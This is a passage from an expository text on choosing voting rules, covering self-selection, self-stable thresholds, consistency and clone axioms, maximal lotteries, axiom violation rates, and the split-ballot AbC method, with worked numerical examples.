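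Koray and Slinko restrict the rivals instead, objecting that the universal test compares a rule with "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". Suppose a constitution allows only efficient rules, which never elect an alternative when all the voters prefer some other one. If there are at least three voters, and every efficient alternative wins under at least one of the remaining rivals, only two kinds of rule choose themselves. One is dictatorship. The other, which they call a Pareto anti-dictatorship, always elects the efficient alternative that one particular voter likes least.

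They defend the new rule on the grounds that it is efficient, depends on everyone's opinions and gives nobody an unfair advantage. That seems too generous. The rule gives up anonymity, and when every alternative is somebody's first choice, as in the nine-voter election, all of them are efficient and the named voter's last choice wins whatever the others think. A named voter who understands this can become a dictator again by putting their real favourite last. If one of the four voters who rank *a*, *b*, *c* were the anti-dictator, an honest ballot would elect *c*, but the false ballot *c*, *b*, *a* would elect *a*.

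A group could go further and test a rule only against a short list of serious rivals. Kemeny, for instance, does well against Borda when there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters. If there is a Condorcet winner, Kemeny elects it, so it selects itself. If there is a cycle, Kemeny overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, and Borda can elect only the Kemeny winner or the alternative that the Kemeny winner beats. Kemeny therefore selects itself here too, unless the three majorities are exactly equal, in which case tie-breaks decide. This is an advantage over Borda, but it depends on the list, and adding a newly proposed third rule may reverse the result.

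The test can also be relaxed by letting a rule select another member of its own family instead of itself. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) finds that with this change alone, the only families that pass are the trivial family of all neutral rules and families containing only dictatorships and anti-dictatorships. A weaker version of the test admits a large class of scoring rules that allow ties, but the corresponding families based on Condorcet winners and on efficiency fail. Because restricting the profiles favours Condorcet rules and relaxing what counts as "itself" favours scoring rules, someone who already prefers either kind can find a version of self-selection to support it.

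### Choosing a threshold before knowing the issues

Koray's voters know exactly what each rule will produce. People writing a constitution generally don't. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study a group that will vote yes or no on future proposals to change the status quo. The rule is a threshold *s*, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Each voter *i* knows only a probability *p*ᵢ of supporting a future proposal, and the voters' opinions are independent of one another. A voter gets one unit of benefit when the decision goes their way and nothing when it doesn't, so each voter wants the threshold that gives the best chance of being on the winning side. For voter *i* that chance is

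*p*ᵢ × P(at least *s* − 1 others support the change) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × P(at most *s* − 1 others support it).

A threshold *s* is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold, fewer than *s* voters strictly prefer that alternative to *s*, which is too few to replace it. Self-stability is easier to satisfy than self-selection, because the existing rule stays unless enough people vote to remove it.

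When all the voters have the same *p*, each of them wants simple majority rule, even if they are all very conservative. Suppose there are five voters and each supports only one proposal in a hundred. If exactly three support a proposal, any given voter has a three in five chance of being among them, and so would like it to pass. If exactly two support it, the chance is only two in five, and the voter would like it to fail. A threshold of three produces both results. With an odd number of such voters, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold.

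Differences between voters can change this. Suppose a group has four conservatives with *p* = 0.01 and six reformers with *p* = 0.99. Barberà and Jackson calculate that the conservatives would most like a threshold of eight votes and the reformers a threshold of four. Simple majority, a threshold of six, is not self-stable, because the six reformers want a lower threshold and have enough votes to adopt it. Thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, because neither group is large enough to change them.

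Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another of their examples, voters 1, 2 and 3 have *p* = 1/2, voter 4 has 3/8 and voter 5 has 3/16. The table shows the probability that a voter is a supporter, given the total number of supporters.

| Number of supporters | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.157 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.717 | 0.567 | 0.283 |
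| 4 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.519 |
| Preferred threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A voter's preferred threshold is the smallest number of supporters at which the probability exceeds one half. Each voter likes a threshold less the further it is from their preferred one. If the threshold is three, voters 1, 2 and 3 have enough votes to lower it to two. But once it is two, a change needs only two votes, so voters 4 and 5 can raise it back to three. If it is four, voters 1 to 4 lower it. If it is one or five, every voter wants to change it.

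Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable threshold always exists if there are only two types of voter, or if the median of the voters' preferred thresholds is at least a simple majority. They also prove that if a group has no self-stable threshold, the opposite group, in which each *p* becomes 1 − *p*, has one. In that sense, fewer than half of possible groups lack one. A self-stable threshold also always exists if the group considers only thresholds of at least a simple majority. A separate reason to exclude lower thresholds is that they let one half of the voters pass a change and the other half then repeal it.

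### A separate threshold for amendments

Barberà and Jackson represent a constitution with its own amendment rule as a pair (*s*, *S*), where *s* is the number of votes needed to pass an ordinary proposal and *S* is the number needed to change *s*. The pair is self-stable if, for every alternative to *s*, fewer than *S* voters prefer it to *s*.

Every group has at least one self-stable constitution. Requiring a simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for amendments always works, because at least one voter will object to raising the ordinary threshold and at least one will object to lowering it. Setting the ordinary threshold at the median of the voters' preferred thresholds also works, with any amendment threshold of at least a simple majority. The troublesome five-voter group can therefore decide ordinary proposals by three votes and amendments by five. Requiring four votes for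 amendments would also work, since only three voters want to lower the ordinary threshold and only one wants to raise it.

The familiar combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments has no such guarantee. Suppose that nine of ten voters support almost every proposal and one supports almost none. If exactly five people support a proposal, each of the nine has about a five in nine chance of being among them, so all nine would prefer a threshold of five to the simple majority of six. Their nine votes exceed the two-thirds needed to change it. The tenth voter could block the change only if amendments required unanimity, which leaves open whether one voter should have that power.

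An amendment threshold lower than the ordinary one can cause problems, because a majority too small to pass a measure under the rule can still change the rule. Until 2000, school bond measures in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters statewide could change that requirement by a simple majority. Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55%, passed with 53.4%, a share too small to approve a school bond under either threshold.

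These results depend on voters deciding about the rule while the issues are still uncertain. Barberà and Jackson construct an eight-voter group in which a threshold of five is self-stable. Suppose a proposal has four supporters, one too few to pass. All four would gain immediately from lowering the threshold to four, and two of them would lose almost nothing in the future. A fifth voter opposes the proposal but expects to benefit later from easier change. If these voters put suitable weights on the present and the future, all five vote to lower the threshold, and it falls. A rule that is self-stable before a proposal is made may therefore be voted out while one is pending, which is a further reason to settle amendments at a separate time.

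### When the rival rules may treat voters unequally

Barberà and Jackson compare only thresholds, which count everyone's vote equally, though they acknowledge that dictatorships are self-stable too. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) asks what happens if a group may also vote for rules that favour some of its members.

Simple majority is then much less secure. Suppose there are five voters, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. Under simple majority, each gets their way with probability 11/16, or about 0.69. Voters 1, 2 and 3 propose that only their votes should count, still by majority. Each of them would then get their way with probability 3/4, so all three gain, and their three votes are enough to adopt the change. The threshold of three was self-stable only because nobody could make this proposal.

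Gafni proves that, for voters of this kind, only dictatorship is sure to survive if indifferent voters may vote either way on a change of rule. The result covers all rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and unanimous voters always get their way. If indifferent voters always support the existing rule, some other rules can survive too, but only three kinds survive regardless of what voters expect about future proposals: dictatorship, majority rule among three people, and rules under which one person has a veto but needs the agreement of one partner from a fixed list.

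Foresight and amendment rules can both slow the concentration of power. Voters may reject a tempting change if they expect it to lead to a worse one. In calculations for four and five voters, Gafni found additional stable rules when voters looked ahead. Requiring unanimity for amendments protects simple majority when the number of voters is odd. However, Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule is enough, because whoever controls ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies may be able to make it ineffective. Neither model includes this political risk, which matters more for a state than for a club.

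### Coherence and merit

The obvious objection to self-selection is that it rewards coherence regardless of the rule's merits. A dictatorship passes the strictest form of the test, and nearly every reasonable rule fails it. So passing isn't enough to make a rule good, and it is hard to see why a good rule should have to pass.

Koray and Slinko answer the second point. They write that a rule that fails to choose itself "rejects itself according to its own rationale". People who lose an election are supposed to accept the result because the rule that produced it deserves their respect. If that rule, applied to the same people's preferences, selects a different rule, the losers have a fair complaint. On this view, self-selection concerns a rule's authority, which it may need as well as good results.

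The reply has less force against Borda than it first appears. People favour Borda because it uses whole rankings, and a ballot with only two rules gives it almost no ranking to use. In the first five-voter example, suppose the ballot has four rules, each electing a different alternative. The voters' rankings of the rules then match their rankings of *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, and Borda selects itself. It fails the two-way test only because dropping losing options can change its result, a property its supporters already knew about. Koray's proof makes the same connection for every neutral rule. Anyone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives can therefore reject universal self-selectivity for the same reason, without conceding that their favourite rule lacks authority.

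The complaint is more serious when a group will vote on its rule and enough voters want to replace it to succeed. Then a failure of self-stability predicts that the rule will be replaced, and the group can act in advance by changing the threshold for amendments. Barberà and Jackson say that their theory concerns which constitutions will last, not which are better. A group might reasonably choose its rule on other grounds and use self-stability to decide how hard that rule should be to change. Much the same advice applies to a group that uses AbC. AbC picks among the candidate rules without being one of them, so it never has to select itself, but the members can still vote to abandon it.

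## Narrowing the candidates with consistency axioms

AbC compares only the candidate rules it is given, so a group must first choose those rules. It can use axioms to do this before anyone votes. An axiom describes how a rule must behave on every possible profile, so a single counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to remove a rule. In the nine-voter election, plurality elects *a* although *b* is the Condorcet winner. A group that requires its rule to elect Condorcet winners can therefore remove plurality.

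AbC needs this step because a rule that returns the same ranking whatever the ballots has a split distance of zero, so AbC would always choose it. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by considering only anonymous and neutral rules. Those two axioms still leave an enormous number of rules, and a group that wants a shorter list must add requirements that people may reasonably dispute. Grossi remarks that some axioms are more intuitive than others but none is beyond question.

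Two such requirements, population consistency and its counterpart for duplicated options, limit an organiser's power to change the winner by splitting the voters into groups or adding duplicate options to the ballot.

### When two electorates join

For rules that return winners, population consistency means that any alternative that wins in each of two separate groups also wins, alone or in a tie, when the groups vote together. A strong form adds that, if there are such alternatives, no others win. Instant runoff fails even the basic form. Suppose two districts of 13 voters cast these ballots:

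| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In District 1, *c* has the fewest first places and drops out. Its three ballots pass to *a*, which beats *b* by 7 to 6. In District 2, *b* drops out and *a* beats *c* by 7 to 6. When the districts vote together, *a* has eight first places and each rival has nine, so *a* drops out first and *b* beats *c* by 17 to 9, even though *a* would beat either rival head to head by 17 to 9. An official who chooses whether to count the districts separately or together can therefore determine whether *a* wins.

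Positional scoring rules pass both forms because points add up across districts. If *a* has the highest total in each district, it has the highest total overall. Conversely, Young's 1975 theorem shows that only scoring rules satisfy the strong form together with the theorem's other axioms, which include continuity. Without continuity, the remaining axioms would also allow chains of scoring rules, in which a second list of points breaks the ties left by the first, a third breaks the ties left by the second, and so on.

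Continuity, roughly, lets a few voters break a tie in a very large group but not overturn its clear decision. Plurality with ties broken by Borda violates it. Suppose a thousand voters split their first places equally between *a* and *b*, and Borda favours *a*, so *a* wins. One more voter who puts *b* first makes *b* the winner, and would do so even if there were a million copies of the original thousand. Young's theorem also allows scoring rules that give more points for lower positions, so a group needs monotonicity as well to keep only the familiar kind.

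### The conflict with Condorcet winners

No scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there are three or more alternatives. More generally, Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that no rule that returns winners can both satisfy population consistency and always elect a Condorcet winner.

Nine voters are enough to show this. Of the first six, two rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank *c*, *a*, *b*, which makes two copies of Condorcet's cycle. The rule has to elect somebody, so suppose it elects *a*, alone or in a tie. (If it elects *b* or *c* instead, the same argument works with the candidates relabelled.) Now add three voters, two who rank *a*, *c*, *b* and one who ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. Among these three, *a* is the Condorcet winner and must win. Population consistency then requires *a* to be among the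 winners when all nine vote. But in the full group *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 5 to 4, so *c* must be the only winner.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) report that, with three candidates and rules that may return ties, the conflict first arises at nine voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) found refinements of maximin that avoid it with up to seven voters. A small committee choosing among three candidates can therefore have both properties, but a large electorate can't.

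Kemeny always puts a Condorcet winner first, so it must fail population consistency as a rule for choosing winners, but it satisfies a version of the axiom for rankings. In its strong form, this version says that if two groups have any resulting rankings in common, the results for the combined group are exactly those shared rankings. Kemeny satisfies this because distances add across groups, just as points do, so a ranking with the smallest total distance to each group's ballots also has the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies this version together with a Condorcet condition for rankings. That condition requires that no alternative be ranked directly above one that beats it head to head, and that if two adjacent alternatives are evenly matched, the ranking with the two swapped is also a result.

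The two versions differ because groups can agree on a winner without agreeing on a ranking. Suppose five of 13 voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*; four rank *b*, *c*, *a*; and four rank *c*, *a*, *b*. Kemeny returns *a*, *b*, *c*. In a second group of seven voters, four rank *a*, *c*, *b* and three rank *c*, *a*, *b*, and Kemeny returns *a*, *c*, *b*. Both groups elect *a*. When they join, *c* beats each rival 11 to 9, and Kemeny returns *c*, *a*, *b*. This result violates the winner version of the axiom. The ranking version does not apply, since the groups' rankings differ below first place.

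This makes the ranking version a weak filter. Plurality, veto and Borda pass it because an alternative's points in the combined group are the sum of its points in the two groups. Instant runoff also passes if its ranking lists alternatives in reverse order of elimination. When both groups eliminate alternatives in the same order, the alternative with the fewest first places in each group at a given stage also has the fewest in the combined group. Population consistency therefore removes two of the five standard rules if voters want a winner, but none if they want a ranking.

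### Duplicated options

In 1934 Oregon elected a Democratic governor, Charles Martin, with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican who ran as an independent after narrowly losing his party's primary, received 95,519, and the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, received 86,923. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) uses this election as an example of vote splitting, since the two Republicans together won nearly 60% of the vote. Either Republican would probably have won if the other had not run, but nobody can be sure because plurality ballots record only first choices.

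A set of alternatives is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider (an alternative not in the set) between any two of them. Voters may still have strong preferences among clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of its set wins or whether any particular outsider wins.

In the nine-voter election, *b* and *c* are clones, because every voter puts *a* either first or last. Plurality elects *a* when all three stand, but if either *b* or *c* withdraws, the other beats *a* by 5 to 4. Plurality therefore fails the axiom on these ballots.

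Cloning can also help the alternative that is cloned. Suppose three voters prefer *a* to *b* and two prefer *b* to *a*, so *a* wins under Borda or veto. A new alternative *b*′ then joins, and every voter ranks it just below *b*. Under Borda, *b* now wins with 7 points to 6 for *a* and 2 for *b*′. Under veto, the three voters who ranked *b* last now rank *b*′ last, so *b* wins because no one ranks it last. Under either rule, *b*'s supporters could win by nominating a slightly worse version of their own candidate.

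Kemeny also fails. In the 13-voter election above, it picks the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, which has 16 disagreements with the ballots. The next best rankings, including *c*, *a*, *b*, have 18 each. If we add a copy of *a* that every voter ranks directly below *a*, placing both above *c* creates 16 disagreements with the eight voters who prefer *c* to *a*, instead of eight. The best ranking with *a* on top now has 28 disagreements, while *c*, *a*, copy, *b* has 27, so the winner changes from *a* to *c*.

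Several rules do satisfy independence of clones. One is instant runoff, because when it eliminates a clone that clone's ballots pass to the remaining clones first. Three others work from head-to-head majorities:

- Ranked Pairs takes the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the alternative that no accepted majority counts against.
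- Split Cycle discards the smallest majority in every cycle, and elects whichever alternatives are then undefeated.
- Schulze's method compares two alternatives by the strongest chain of majorities leading from each to the other, where a chain is as strong as its smallest majority.

Ranked Pairs loses independence of clones if it handles ties by returning every alternative that wins under some ordering of the equal majorities. Using one designated voter's ballot to settle the order restores the property but violates anonymity.

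### Choosing the right clone

Independence of clones requires *b* or *c* to win the nine-voter election but does not determine which. Composition consistency, a stronger axiom, requires a rule to give the same result when applied in two stages as when applied directly to the full ballots. The first stage treats each set of clones as a single alternative and finds the winning set, and the second finds the winner within that set. On the nine ballots, the set containing *b* and *c* beats *a* by 5 to 4, and *b* beats *c* by 6 to 3. A composition-consistent rule that decides two-way contests by majority therefore elects *b*. Instant runoff is independent of clones but elects *c*, so it is not composition-consistent.

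Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues checked whether other clone-independent rules satisfy the stronger axiom. They found that Schulze's method and Split Cycle do not. Ranked Pairs satisfies it if a designated voter breaks ties, but this gives one voter special treatment. A version of the uncovered set rule also satisfies it, but often fails to decide because it names a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner.

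They also found a way to repair any neutral rule that returns winners. The repaired rule sorts the alternatives into nested sets of clones, applies the original rule to the outermost sets, and then repeats this within the winning set. It keeps the original rule's anonymity and decisiveness, and still elects Condorcet winners if the original did. On the nine ballots, repaired plurality elects *b*.

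The repair is fragile, though. If a tenth voter arrives and ranks *b*, *a*, *c*, then *b* and *c* are no longer clones, and the repaired rule reverts to ordinary plurality. *a* has four first places to three each for *b* and *c*, so adding a voter who ranks *b* first makes *b* lose. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues acknowledge that the repair can break monotonicity and the guarantee that voters aren't worse off for turning up. They prove weaker versions of these properties that cover only changes that leave the sets of clones intact.

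The results are worse for rules that return rankings, because no anonymous rule of this kind is composition-consistent. One counterexample has two voters with opposite rankings, *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a*. A neutral and anonymous rule must treat any two evenly matched alternatives as tied and return both orders. Treating *a* and *b* as clones therefore gives four tied rankings in which *a* and *b* are neighbours, while treating *b* and *c* as clones gives four in which *b* and *c* are neighbours. Composition consistency requires the rule's output to equal both sets, which is impossible because the sets differ. The problem doesn't arise with an odd number of voters.

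How much a group should care about clones depends on what it is voting on. Exact clones are unlikely in political elections, because with thousands of voters somebody will usually rank another candidate between two similar ones. They are much more likely when the alternatives are drafts of a text, web pages or outputs of an AI system, because anyone can produce a slight variant with almost no effort.

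### Allowing a lottery

Brandl and Brandt prove that, under some mild conditions, no rule that picks winners without using chance satisfies both population consistency and independence of clones. The most important condition is that adding a single voter can always break a tie. Without it, some rules satisfy both independence of clones and the basic form of population consistency. One such rule eliminates an alternative only if every voter prefers the same rival to it, so it often elects nearly all of the alternatives.

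The conflict disappears if the result may be a lottery, which assigns each alternative a probability of winning. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proved that population consistency and composition consistency together single out one such rule, maximal lotteries. That proof describes an electorate by shares of voters, and the later paper by Brandl and Brandt extends it to electorates with a definite number of voters. The extended proof requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, and Brandl and Brandt report that other rules can satisfy both axioms when the supply is finite.

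The rule can be described as a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the player whose alternative wins head to head receives the margin of victory from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, naming it every time is the only such strategy, so it wins for certain. In the 13-voter election, *a* beats *b* by 5 votes, *b* beats *c* by 5, and *c* beats *a* by 3. The maximal lottery gives *a* and *c* a probability of 5/13 each and *b* a probability of 3/13. Against an opponent who always names *a*, for example, a player using this lottery expects to lose 5 × 3/13 by naming *b* and win 3 × 5/13 by naming *c*, which cancel out.

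Adding the copy of *a* to this election doesn't change the lottery. Every voter prefers *a* to the copy, so *a* keeps its 5/13 and the copy gets zero, whereas under Kemeny the copy made *a* lose. Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency because margins add up when groups merge, so a lottery that doesn't lose on average in either group can't lose on average in the combined group. They also avoid the nine-voter contradiction in much the same way that rankings did. The six voters in the cycle choose each alternative with probability one third, and the other three choose *a* for certain. The two groups have no lottery in common, so the axiom doesn't prevent the combined group from electing *c*.

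Random dictatorship, a better-known random rule, picks one ballot at random and elects its first choice. It satisfies population consistency and independence of clones but not composition consistency. In the nine-voter election, it elects *b* with probability 2/9 and *c* with probability 3/9, although twice as many voters prefer *b* to *c* as prefer *c* to *b*.

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that many people would object to choosing a president by lottery. They think chance is more acceptable for small repeated decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, and point out that the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget. Apart from exact ties, maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Still, a group that needs a full ranking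 can't use a lottery over winners without some further step.

### The rules compared

The table treats each rule as a way of choosing winners. Ranked Pairs uses a designated voter to break ties.

| Rule | Population consistency | Elects Condorcet winners | Independence of clones | Composition consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | no | no | no |
| Veto | yes | no | no | no |
| Borda | yes | no | no | no |
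| Instant runoff | no | no | yes | no |
| Kemeny | no | yes | no | no |
| Split Cycle | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked Pairs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Random dictatorship | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Counting the "yes" entries would credit a rule twice for related properties, because any rule that satisfies composition consistency also satisfies independence of clones. Nurmi's scoring method can have the same problem. The table also marks a rule "no" whether it breaks an axiom in one election out of two or in one out of a million.

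### How often a rule breaks an axiom

A group can instead estimate how often each rule fails on ballots like its own. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, define the axiom violation rate as

number of violations ÷ (number of axioms × number of profiles).

They studied rules that elect committees. Each profile had 50 voters and five to seven alternatives, and committees ranged from one member to one fewer than the number of alternatives. They generated 25,000 profiles from each of several statistical models of voters' preferences, with separate samples for each number of alternatives and committee size, and checked 13 axioms.

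The table gives some of their results for seven alternatives, averaged over all the models and committee sizes. The Condorcet axiom requires the rule to elect a committee whose every member beats every non-member head to head, if one exists. Dummett's condition requires that if a group of voters is large enough to deserve k seats, and they all put the same k alternatives in their top k places, the rule elects all of those alternatives.

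| Method | All 13 axioms | Condorcet | Dummett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Plurality (top scorers elected) | 9.9% | 61.9% | 6.2% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% |
| Fewest possible violations | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Borda does much better here than its many formal failures suggest. On average, it violates fewer axioms than the single transferable vote, the committee version of instant runoff, even though the single transferable vote always satisfies Dummett's condition. Caiata and colleagues searched for better lists of points but improved on Borda only slightly. For electing one winner from seven alternatives, their search lowered the violation rate on a mixture of all the models from 1.0% to 0.8%. A neural network trained to avoid violations averaged 1.7% across the models, but voters would find it much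 harder to see why it elected a given committee.

The overall averages double-count some failures too, because some of the 13 axioms imply others. They also depend on the ballots, since a violation rate can be low either because the rule usually satisfies the axiom when it applies or because the axiom seldom applies. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of like-minded voters large enough for the proportionality axioms to apply were rare in Scottish local elections. It would be more informative to divide the violations by the number of profiles on which the axiom could have been broken, and to report that number too.

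Voting rules often violate some other axioms in real elections. *New Fairness Criteria for Truncated Ballots* (2024) tested several committee rules on Scottish ballots against criteria for what should happen when certain incomplete ballots are removed. At least one rule violated the criteria in about 30% of the elections, and the failure rate varied substantially between rules.

Caiata and colleagues did not measure population consistency or independence of clones, because their method examines one profile and one result at a time and these axioms compare results across profiles. They leave extending the method to future work, though the extension is simple in principle. To test independence of clones, an analyst could insert a copy next to one alternative on every ballot and recount each election. To test population consistency, the analyst could repeatedly split the voters at random into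 two groups, keep the splits in which both groups elect the same alternative, and count how often the whole electorate elects a different one.

### What the filter leaves

Small changes in the list of axioms can leave a group with too many rules or none. Suppose it wants a single winner and requires anonymity, neutrality, continuity, monotonicity and population consistency. Every positional scoring rule meets these requirements, but no rule meets them all if the group also insists on electing Condorcet winners. If it then replaces population consistency with independence of clones, it can choose among Split Cycle, Schulze's method and others. These all elect *b* on the nine ballots but can disagree when majorities form a cycle.

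A group that wants a ranking can keep all five standard rules if it requires population consistency, but only Kemeny if it also requires Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition. Adding independence of clones would rule out Kemeny too. It seems wiser to require an axiom only if the group would reject a rule for a single violation, however rare, and to compare rules by how often they violate the other axioms, which usually leaves more candidates.

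## Measuring how well each rule agrees with itself on split ballots

A group with a set *F* of candidate rules and a profile *σ* still needs a rule picking rule to choose from *F*. If it returns several rules, Berker and colleagues suggest breaking the tie with an order of the rules. The definition of a rule picking rule sets no standard of quality, so a method that always returns Borda qualifies, as does one that returns whichever rule in *F* ranks a particular alternative highest.

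AbC returns the rule whose result would probably change least if the group collected its ballots again. Few groups can do that, so AbC splits the ballots they already have into two sets and compares each rule's results on them. Berker and colleagues released the method in August 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the conference abstract, they put more weight on developing and evaluating AI agents, but the principle is the same.

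### The procedure

1. Fix the list of candidate rules.
2. Flip a coin for each voter to assign that voter to side 1 or side 2.
3. Apply each candidate rule to the ballots on side 1, and separately to those on side 2.
4. For each rule, measure the distance between its two results.
5. Repeat with new coin flips, and average each rule's distances.
6. Pick the rule with the lowest average.

In symbols, if *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the ballots on the two sides,

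AbC(*F*, *σ*) = the rule *f* in *F* that minimises E[KT(*f*(*σ*₁), *f*(*σ*₂))],

where KT is the Kendall tau distance and E is the average over all the ways the coins can fall. With a handful of voters one can go through every split and get the exact average, and with more voters an analyst estimates it from a sample.

The coin flips rarely produce two sides of equal size, and with *n* voters, one side is empty with probability 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹. When this happens, Berker and colleagues treat every rule as returning a complete tie on the empty side, so these splits add the same amount to each rule's average and don't affect which rule is chosen.

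### Why ties cost half a point

Written as a formula, the Kendall tau distance is

KT = (pairs in opposite orders) + ½ × (pairs tied in at least one ranking).

The rankings *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c* are one point apart. If the second ranking instead puts *a* first and ties *b* with *c*, the distance is half a point. With three alternatives, the largest possible distance is three points, between a ranking and its reverse.

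A pair that is tied in both rankings also adds half a point to the distance, so a ranking with a tie is some distance from itself. That is odd for a measure of distance, but it prevents a rule from getting a perfect score of zero by always tying all the alternatives. Neutrality requires that exchanging *a* and *b* on every ballot exchanges them in the result. This excludes a rule that always returns one fixed ranking without ties, but not a rule that always ties everything, since exchanging two tied alternatives changes nothing.

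Berker and colleagues took the figure of one half from a correlation coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall devised for rankings with ties. The figure also makes intuitive sense. If a rule ordered a pair by tossing a coin on each side of the split, the two orders would differ half the time, so the average penalty would be half a point, the same as for declaring a tie.

### Six voters, two rules

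Berker and colleagues illustrate AbC with an electorate in three equal groups, each of *k* voters. The first group ranks the alternatives *a* > *b* > *c*, the second *a* > *c* > *b*, and the third *b* > *c* > *a*. The candidate rules are plurality and veto.

When *k* = 2, there are six voters and 2⁶, or 64, equally likely splits. Across the whole electorate, *a* has four first places, *b* has two and *c* has none. Each alternative has two last places.

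Under plurality, *c* never has a first place on either side, so neither *a* nor *b* can rank below it, and these pairs lose points only through ties. *a* ties with *c* on one side when all four voters who rank *a* first land on the other, which happens in 8 of the 64 splits. *b* ties with *c* on one side when both voters who rank *b* first land on the other, which happens in 32.

Overall, *a* leads *b* by two first places. In 20 splits, *a* leads by one on each side, so the sides agree. In 30 splits, *a* leads by two on one side and ties on the other. In the remaining 14, *b* leads on one side.

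| Pair | Plurality: opposite | Plurality: tied | Plurality: cost | Veto: opposite | Veto: tied | Veto: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 14 | 30 | 29/64 | 40 | 24 | 52/64 |
| *a*, *c* | 0 | 8 | 4/64 | 40 | 24 | 52/64 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 | 32 | 16/64 | 40 | 24 | 52/64 |
| Total | | | 49/64 | | | 156/64 |

The split distance is 49/64 (about 0.77) for plurality and 156/64 (about 2.44) for veto, so AbC picks plurality. It would also pick plurality if the voters had to split into two groups of three, where the averages are 0.6 for plurality and 2.4 for veto.

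Berker and colleagues bound these values instead of calculating them. They prove that for any *k* of at least 2, plurality's distance is at most 1.3125 and veto's is at least 1.5, which is enough to choose between the two rules. The bounds are loose because they count a full point for *a* and *b* on every split under plurality, but only half a point for each pair under veto. The real gap is much larger, and it widens as the electorate grows. With 30 voters, the exact distances are about 0.07 for plurality and 2.74 for veto. In their conference slides, Berker and colleagues note that for large *k* plurality's distance is close to 0 and veto's is close to 3.

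Veto does so badly because its two sides can never put a pair in the same order. Since *a* and *b* have two last places each, if *a* has one more than *b* on one side, *b* has one more than *a* on the other. The two results are therefore exact reverses, except that any pair tied on one side is tied on both. More voters only make ties rarer, which pushes the distance towards its maximum.

The same subtraction works for every positional scoring rule, since *a*'s lead over *b* on one side is its lead in the whole electorate minus its lead on the other side. The sides agree about the pair only if each gets part of the overall lead. They are likely to agree when that lead is large compared with the number of ballots that count towards it, and they can't agree when there is no lead. Under plurality or veto, they also can't agree when the lead is a single vote, because a vote can't be shared between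 the sides.

### When a tie beats a decision

As a result, a rule that ties all the candidates can score better in a close election than one that doesn't. Two independent coin tosses contradict each other half the time, but when voters are evenly divided, the two sides of a split nearly always do. In the six-voter example, such a rule has a distance of 1.5, which is worse than plurality's but better than veto's.

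It does better still in the nine-voter election. These are the averages over all 512 splits:

| Rule | Pairs in opposite orders | Pairs with a tie | Split distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.05 | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| Borda | 1.36 | 0.77 | 1.74 |
| Veto | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Everything tied | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |

If AbC were choosing among plurality, Borda and the rule that ties everything, it would pick the rule that ties everything. So although the half-point penalty for a tie stops that rule from winning automatically, the rule can still win. For Borda to beat it here, the penalty would have to be more than about 0.61.

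A group can leave such a rule off its list. But a more reasonable rule, one that declares a tie whenever a contest is close, benefits from the same arithmetic. Whether these ties are a fault depends on what the group needs. A reviewing panel might want to know that two proposals are too close to separate, but a group filling a single post has to choose one candidate.

The penalty for a tie also affects the choice between ordinary rules. Plurality contradicts itself less often than Borda on the nine ballots but produces more than twice as many ties. If the penalty is less than about 0.35, plurality has the lower distance, so AbC selects it and *a* wins. At any higher penalty, AbC selects Borda and *b* wins, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

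When veto is added to plurality and Borda, AbC's choice changes again, this time to veto. Nobody ranks *b* last, so veto puts *b* first on both sides of nearly every split, and only the order of *a* and *c* is in doubt. Veto returns the ranking *b*, *c*, *a*, which in this example also happens to be the Kemeny ranking.

### Ballots that rank only some alternatives

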